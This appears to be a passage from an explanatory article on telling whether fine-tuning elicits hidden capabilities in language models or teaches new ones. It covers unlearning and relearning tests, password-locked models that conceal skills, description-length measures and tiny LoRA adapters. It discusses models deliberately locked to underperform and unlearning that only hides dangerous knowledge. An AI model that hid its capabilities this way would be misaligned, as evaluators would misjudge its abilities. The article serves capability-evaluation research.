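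Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo copies on arithmetic solutions with the numbers masked, which removes most of the arithmetic but keeps the layout and wording. Full solutions became effective earlier in the model's development, while masked ones worked best on later copies. The later copies may already have been able to do the sums and mainly needed a way of setting them out, or they may have been better at learning from partial text.

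### Relearning some facts and testing others

Facts can be separated much more cleanly than skills, because one fact often contains no information about another. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test whether *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, removes the knowledge or only hides it.

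Earlier researchers measured how quickly a model relearned facts it was supposed to have forgotten. Deeb and Roger object that no reliable baseline exists for what speed is suspicious, and that the retraining may simply teach the facts again. They avoid both problems by splitting the facts at random into two groups, retraining the model on one group, and testing it only on the other.

Suppose the facts are the years in which events took place. Learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 does not tell a model when an unrelated treaty was signed. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. The retraining can work because unlearning hid both facts in the same way, so making one accessible again may also expose the other.

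They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. In each test they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others, using multiple-choice questions. They report a recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Both models get the same practice with the question format, so format repair alone should not raise the recovery rate much. For facts from pretraining, including historical dates, exam questions and questions about dangerous knowledge, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. Unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

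The rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model got 60% of four-option questions right, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would get 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 80% of the original's advantage over chance.

To check that retraining does not teach the test facts, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never learned any of these birth years, retrained it on some, and tested it on others. It got at most 31.2% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the difference could be because the researchers chose the best result among several learning rates and training lengths. That choice uses the test answers, but picking one of 36 combinations conveys only about 5 bits, while the answers to 157 four-option questions contain 314 bits.

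The check covers the invented birthdays but not the facts behind the 88% figure, because no one has a version of Llama 3 that was pretrained without those facts. The argument about them depends on how well the researchers chose facts that give no clues about one another. Shared information is therefore the remaining explanation, and it is more plausible for exam questions than for dates.

Results for the invented birthdays were quite different. The researchers taught them to the model by fine-tuning before applying the unlearning methods. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so the model recovered little or nothing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to erase. As with the password locks, results for planted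 knowledge may not apply to knowledge from pretraining.

A model may still have the facts even if the recovery rate is low. If it hid each fact in a different way, exposing some would not expose the rest. The researchers built a model that hid some invented birthdays while still answering questions about others, which should have made the hiding more specific. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays had dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back up to 83%. This reassuring result suggests that retraining can work even when hiding is selective, but it comes from only one artificial case.

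The design does not extend easily to skills. Deeb and Roger say that it would be hard to split coding into parts that share little information. Greenblatt and colleagues came close to the design when they unlocked coding by training on mathematics, but an algebra solution and a program have more in common than two strangers' birthdays do. Algebra and programming both benefit from careful work in small steps, and a model could learn to work that way from either.

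### Students that outdo their teachers

Using a teacher that lacks the skill also limits what training can teach. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model trains on labels or answers from a weaker one. If the student ends up better than its teacher, copying cannot explain the difference, and the student's earlier knowledge is an obvious possible explanation. For example, the locked models beat Llama 7B after training on its answers.

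But a student can also outdo its teacher by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. Take the earlier problem of finding a threshold among 1,024 gaps, and suppose that the teacher labels each number correctly only 70% of the time, with random errors. Each label then supplies at most

1 − H(0.7) ≈ 0.12 bits,

where H is the same entropy function as for right-or-wrong marks. The learner needs 10 bits, so it needs at least 84 labels. With enough labels on well-chosen numbers, it can work out where the threshold is and label every number correctly, even though its teacher gets 30% of them wrong and it knew nothing about the threshold beforehand.

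The same formula shows roughly how the number of labels can make up for their quality. A perfect yes-or-no label supplies up to 1 bit, one that is right 90% of the time supplies up to 0.53, and one that is right 60% of the time supplies up to 0.03. About 34 of the 60% labels could therefore give a student as much information as one perfect label. Because a large set of poor labels can teach a great deal, an evaluator who wants to rule out teaching needs the labels to be few as well as poor.

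It also helps if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. If a teacher always puts the threshold 100 places too high, averaging will not correct the error, and a student that puts it in the right place must be relying on something else. Real models' errors are probably partly systematic and partly random. An evaluator could check whether the student correctly answers the problems that the teacher consistently gets wrong.

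Mao and colleagues tested a training signal that contained very little to learn from. They took answers that OLMo-2 wrote at the end of pretraining, when it scored 2.5%, and marked them at random. They then trained two versions of the model on the same answers and marks, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training. The version that had written the answers gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs. The mid-training version started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points, and its best run reached 80%.

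Neither the answers nor the marks could have taught much arithmetic, and both copies received identical training, so the difference must lie in the copies themselves. The gains were larger, at 2.9 and 13.7 points, with the mid-training copy's own answers, so the source of the text matters too. The average gains are small compared with that best run, and they may come from better layout of the answers rather than hidden arithmetic. If the later copy laid out its answers poorly at first, almost any change to its weights had some chance of improving the layout.

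## Measuring how much a model takes from its training

Most of the figures so far measure supplied information, the most that a model could learn from a training signal. Models rarely keep all of it, and some of what they keep is useless, like the random 100-digit number in the earlier example. Absorbed information is the part a model keeps that improves its predictions on new cases.

Researchers have two ways to measure how much a model takes from its training. They can add up the model's losses during training and compare them with its loss on new cases afterwards. Or they can look for the smallest change to the model that produces the behaviour, because a change that can be described in 200 bits can't contain more than 200 bits of information.

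### Adding up the losses

Donoway and colleagues explain excess description length (EDL) with two people, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of the training. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers, or labels. She wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. Sending the weights could take billions of bits, so she sends the labels:

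1. Both copies of the model give a probability to each possible label for the next question. Alice uses these probabilities as a code, so the correct label costs her −log₂ *p* bits to send.
2. Bob decodes the label. Both of them train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
3. They move on to the next question. As the model improves, the labels tend to get cheaper.

Bob needs messages only for the first pass, because he then has all the labels and can train on them again as often as Alice did.

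Part of that cost is for things that will never help with a new question. To find out how much, Alice tests the final model on new questions. If it still needs *L* bits for a typical label, a fresh set of *n* labels would cost her *n* × *L*. The difference between the two costs is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*,

where ℓ₁ is the cost of the first label, ℓ₂ the cost of the second, and so on. Each cost comes from the model as it was just before it trained on that label.

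Suppose that there are five questions with four options each, and that the model starts out guessing:

| Label | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The total is 6.5 bits. Alice then goes over the same five labels several more times, and the final model needs 0.3 bits for a typical new label. Five new labels would take 1.5 bits, so the EDL is 6.5 − 1.5 = 5 bits.

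That is 1 bit per label, although the loss on new questions fell by 1.7 bits, from 2 to 0.3. EDL per label is a lower bound on the improvement because it leaves out the difference between the starting loss and the average loss during the first pass. Donoway and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, which contradicts their own equation.

Random labels should give an EDL of about zero. If Alice's five answers were letters picked at random, none would help predict the next. Each would take 2 bits to encode, and so would every new label afterwards, so the EDL would be 10 − 5 × 2 = 0. The EDL would be zero even if the model had memorised all five letters.

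This result depends on two conditions, although Donoway and colleagues state it as general. First, the model must already know that the answers are letters from A to D. Otherwise even random labels will teach it this, and the EDL will be positive. Second, training must stop before memorising makes the model overconfident. If its loss on new questions rose to 3 bits, the EDL would be 10 − 15 = −5. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that overtraining can make EDL negative. When they shuffled the labels in their own experiments, EDL fell to nearly zero, a useful check that the measure responds to something learnable.

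### Rising and falling returns

A single EDL figure is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. They expect it to fall steadily when training elicits a skill and to rise at first when training teaches one.

Learning the answer format can make the EDL per example high when there are few examples. Suppose the labels are single letters, and a model knows none of the answers and tends to reply in full sentences. The first label takes 8 bits to encode, 2 for the choice of letter and 6 because the model gave letters a low probability. The second takes 4 bits, and every later one takes 2. With two examples, the EDL is 12 − 2 × 2 = 8 bits, all from learning the format, or 4 bits per example. With twenty examples, it is still 8 bits, or 0.4 per example.

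The steep fall after the spike looks like elicitation, even though nothing yet indicates that the model can answer correctly. An evaluator with a small training set could easily stop at that point. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or training the model on the format before measurement starts.

Rising returns come from tasks with many separate parts. Take a task that consists of 100 unrelated facts, where each question is about one of them at random. An unknown fact costs 2 bits and a known one costs nothing, and the model knows a fact once it has seen it. With *K* facts, *n* examples and a saving of Δ bits per known fact, Donoway and colleagues derive approximately

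EDL = *K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)].

For the 100 facts, this gives:

| Examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 53 | 0.53 |
| 179 | 107 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 192 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |

The returns rise because each new fact the model learns widens the gap between the bits used to encode the earlier labels and the bits those labels would take now. They fall once most examples repeat facts the model already knows. Donoway and colleagues place the peak near the point where the model has seen every fact, but their formula puts it at 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the 100 facts. Seeing all 100 takes about 519 examples on average.

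The first row shows that a low EDL doesn't always mean a model learned little. After ten examples, the model has learned nine or ten facts and can answer questions about them perfectly. Encoding the labels took about 19 bits, and all of that information is now in the model. But most new questions are about other facts, so encoding ten new labels would still take about 18 bits, and the EDL is less than 1 bit.

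### Testing the difference between eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues test these predictions in *Bits That Count* (2026), which they describe as the companion to their theoretical paper. The tests cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models they list are Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model with 1 billion.

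Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily when the researchers had reason to think the model already had the skill, and rose at first when they did not.

The tasks in such comparisons may also have differed in other ways, such as difficulty. The controlled experiments deal with this better because they change what a model knows and keep the task the same. In the multiplication experiment described earlier, first teaching the model a related skill cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Donoway and colleagues also say that such interventions can turn a rising curve into a falling one. This is good evidence that prior knowledge affects the curve.

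Inference in the other direction, from the curve to prior knowledge, is weaker. A model could have a skill that stays hidden until it has seen 100 labels and then appears all at once, so that the loss drops from 2 bits per label to 1. With 50 examples, the EDL is zero. With 100 it is 200 − 100 = 100 bits, or 1 per example, and with 200 it is 300 − 200 = 100 bits, or 0.5 per example. EDL per example rises and then falls, as it does for the 100 facts, although the model had the whole skill from the start.

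Something like this could happen in practice, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred answer letters to unlock their multiple-choice models. Computing EDL for password-locked models would show whether the measure classifies them correctly.

EDL per example starts high and then falls when a model learns most from the first few examples. It measures learning speed more exactly because it accounts for how surprising each label was. But it also falls for a model that did not already have the skill and learns it quickly, so the evaluator still needs a comparison model.

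### What else changes the number

EDL depends on how the researchers train the model as well as on what it learns. If Alice used a smaller learning rate, the losses on the five labels might be 2, 2, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5 bits. If enough extra passes then brought the final loss to the same 0.3 bits per label, the EDL would be 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 instead of 5, even though the model, the labels and the final performance would be the same.

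Batch size has a similar effect. Training programs usually process examples in batches, and every label in a batch takes as many bits to encode as it would have before the update. If all five labels were in one batch, each would take 2 bits and the EDL would rise to 8.5 bits.

Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because some training methods extract information more efficiently than others. They advise using the same method when comparing models. That helps, but the same learning rate can suit one model better than another, and the badly suited model will then seem to have absorbed more. Trying several settings for each model and reporting how much the results vary would be safer. The order of the examples also adds some random variation, which matters most in small datasets.

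The measure also assumes that the training and test examples are random samples from the same source. The best-known small datasets break this assumption by design. Ye and colleagues, for example, kept only hard problems. If the training problems are harder to predict than the test problems, their labels take more bits to encode and the EDL comes out too high. If the training problems are unusually easy, the EDL could be negative even for a model that had improved.

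Alice and Bob both have the questions from the start, so Alice doesn't need to send any information contained in the choice of questions. In the earlier threshold example, a learner who knew how the teacher picked the numbers gained 10 bits from that choice alone. Sending the labels would then take no bits, so the EDL would be zero.

When the labels are long written solutions, EDL includes anything the model learns that makes new solutions easier to predict. This includes the writer's favourite phrases, even if learning them doesn't help the model solve more problems. EDL does not yet apply to reward training, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it would take further work.

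### The shortest program that does the task

Looking for the smallest sufficient change avoids some of these problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of task *T* at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on *T* and can use θ.

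Without θ, the program has to do the whole task itself, and its length is *C*(*T*, δ). The information that the model contains about the task is defined as the difference, *C*(*T*, δ) − *C*(*T*, δ | θ). This difference is zero if the model is no help, and close to *C*(*T*, δ) if the model already does the whole task, because the program then has almost nothing to add.

They built three kinds of program. The shortest put a compressed prompt in front of every question. Medium-length programs contained compressed training examples and trained the model on them before it answered. The longest contained ready-made changes to the weights.

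The programs with training examples use Alice's code, but they have to include the questions as well as the answers, which closes the gap in EDL. If somebody chose the questions cleverly, or tried many settings and kept the best, the program still has to contain what they chose. There are fewer than 2^(*b*+1) programs of at most *b* bits, so even the most careful selection can't put much more than *b* bits of information into one.

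Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. One of the 151-kilobyte programs, which are the size of an ordinary photograph from a standard image collection, raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations.

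School arithmetic and the English needed to follow the questions are very unlikely to fit into 545 bytes. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long the program, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. Most of what the task requires must therefore have come from pretraining, although almost any pretrained model would beat one with random weights.

Post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, made the programs much shorter. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes (48 billion bits). After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model's score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

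That may be right, but SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training did more than help the model reach the same score sooner. Both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The researchers say this could explain part of the effect, and they ran the comparison on two other tasks to separate out its influence.

All these lengths are upper bounds, because there is usually no way to rule out a shorter program. In a retraining test, a short program is evidence that the model already had most of what the task needs. If researchers find only long programs, the skill may be missing or they may not have searched well enough.

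The same limitation means nobody can calculate how much information a model contains about a task. That would require knowing *C*(*T*, δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model.

### Training a handful of numbers

Training only a few numbers is another way to limit a change. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model's weights are arranged in large grids called matrices, and a single matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves this matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

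*W*′ = *W* + *AB*.

If *A* has 4,096 rows and one column, and *B* has one row and 4,096 columns, their product has the same shape as *W* but depends on only 8,192 numbers. This is a LoRA of rank 1. In a LoRA of rank 16, *A* has sixteen columns and *B* has sixteen rows. They contain 131,072 numbers in total, still less than 1% as many as in *W*. The added numbers for all the matrices make up an *adapter*, which people can save and share separately from the model.

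Even at rank 1, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers. Morris and colleagues developed TinyLoRA to go much lower. It first finds the strongest directions in each matrix, the ones along which the matrix stretches its input the most. The change to the matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ.

*U*, Σ and *V* come from *W*, and the small matrices *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and many weight matrices can share these numbers, so in the extreme case training adjusts a single number for the whole model.

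In the best-known result, described earlier, training 13 numbers with rewards brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, while training them with demonstrations brought it to 83%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

How impressive this is depends on the untrained model's score, which the paper reports as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table of results. If the model started at 76%, rewards added 15 points and demonstrations added 7. If it started at 88.2%, rewards added only about 3 points, and demonstrations lowered the score by about 5.

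The table's figure comes from an earlier study, which may have used a different prompt or marked the answers differently. The same table gives 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, so the text could also have quoted that figure by mistake. If the untrained model did score 76% under Morris and colleagues' own conditions, some of the 15 points may have come from layout, since the model could apparently score 88.2% without training. Rewards still did better than demonstrations at this size, but the claim that 26 bytes brought a large improvement on GSM8K is doubtful.

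The harder tests give it more support. The same model averaged 40.3% on six sets of maths problems, including GSM8K, before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the full gain. The untrained and fully trained scores again come from the earlier study, so the same caution applies. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and training only had to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. They also mention that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems, in which case part of the gain could come from remembered answers.

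*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, described at the beginning, used a simpler approach and trained weights picked at random. Training as few as 10 to 100 weights could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Because the selection is random, the choice of weights adds no information. The share of the gain recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained weights increases, across model sizes and families, including models trained to reason at length. These counts are also upper bounds, since a better selection might need fewer weights.

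A small update strictly limits how much a model can keep from its training. Morris and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 GSM8K problems in three passes, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The update could hold only 208 bits. That limit also covers any information the researchers added by trying seven learning rates and keeping the best. It excludes only their decisions about the update's design, such as which matrices share a number.

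### How much fits in an adapter

Most retraining tests use much larger updates than this. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter can hold by training adapters on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each picked from 2,048 possibilities. Encoding a sequence takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total, and no skill or knowledge can reduce that. If a sequence takes only 600 bits to encode with the trained model, the model must have stored the other 104.

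These are the results for a small model with 2.2 million parameters. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately:

| Training | Trained numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,200,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
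| LoRA, attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The figures were still rising slowly when training ended, so the true capacities are probably a little higher. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen2.5 models stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per number. This is close to the estimate in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) that whole models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

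At 2 bits per parameter, an ordinary rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The thousand demonstrations in *s1* supplied at most about 4.7 million bits at 1 bit per token, so the adapter could store them about seventeen times over. Knowing that someone trained only a LoRA adapter therefore gives us almost no evidence about whether they taught the model something.

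Donoway and colleagues also report that small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL per trained number exceeds a threshold. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits when training elicited a skill, and more than 1 bit when it taught one.

The threshold for teaching is not far below the capacity that Tan and colleagues measured, so those adapters may have been filling up. The threshold for elicitation is at least 20 times lower, so lack of space can't explain that one. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open. The adapter may have room but be unable to easily change the right part of the model. Tan and colleagues found large differences depending on which layers the adapter changed. On one Qwen model, an adapter on the MLP layers stored more than four times as much as one of about the same size on the attention layers.

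Storing one random sequence doesn't help a model predict the next, so stored information is not the same as absorbed information. Tan and colleagues also measured how much information a model keeps that is specific to its training examples. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with demonstrations and once with rewards. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 94% or 95% in both cases. They then measured how much better each model predicted the training answers than an equal number of new ones, and subtracted the same difference for models trained on other additions. The model trained with demonstrations kept about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the model trained with rewards kept about 57.

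They also planted secret codes in the training data of a second task, where the prompt contained the answers to all the other questions. The model trained on demonstrations stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. The model trained on rewards stored none, because it almost never guessed a code and so there was hardly ever a correct guess to reward. For an evaluator worried that retraining will give the model the answers, this experiment directly measures the difference between the two signals.

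### A short route to a behaviour

A very small update does not prove that the model already had the skill. Each of Tan and colleagues' two-digit codes contains about 6.6 bits, and the model could not have known any of them, because the researchers picked them at random. The model therefore learned something new from a change of about 6.6 bits. Putting ten steps in the right order took about 22 bits in the earlier example, so 208 bits could hold nine such orders.

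A small update that produces a behaviour proves that the original model needed little added information to show it. For a broad skill such as school mathematics, this means that the model already had most of the parts, since 208 bits is far too little to describe them. But the model may have been unable to solve the problems without the part it lacked.

Size is also hard to compare between models. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, and that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. The larger models and the Qwen models may have already learned more mathematics, or each trained number may have had a stronger effect on them. The invented game suggested earlier would help separate these explanations.

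Larger updates are even harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which LoRA adapters on networks with random, frozen weights recovered most of the accuracy of full training. A random network has no skills to elicit, so those adapters must have learned the tasks from the training data.

A model may also need a large update for something it can already do. Kane and colleagues trained Gemma3-27b-it to answer English questions in modern Greek and, separately, to mention birds in almost every sentence. The model needed at least 25% of the adapter's weights to learn either habit about as well as it did with all of them, but only 5% for expressing distress, which it already tended to do. Gemma could almost certainly write Greek beforehand, because 100 steps of training on a few hundred answers would hardly teach a language. But it had no tendency to answer English questions in Greek,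 and changing that took a larger update than bringing out a habit it already had.
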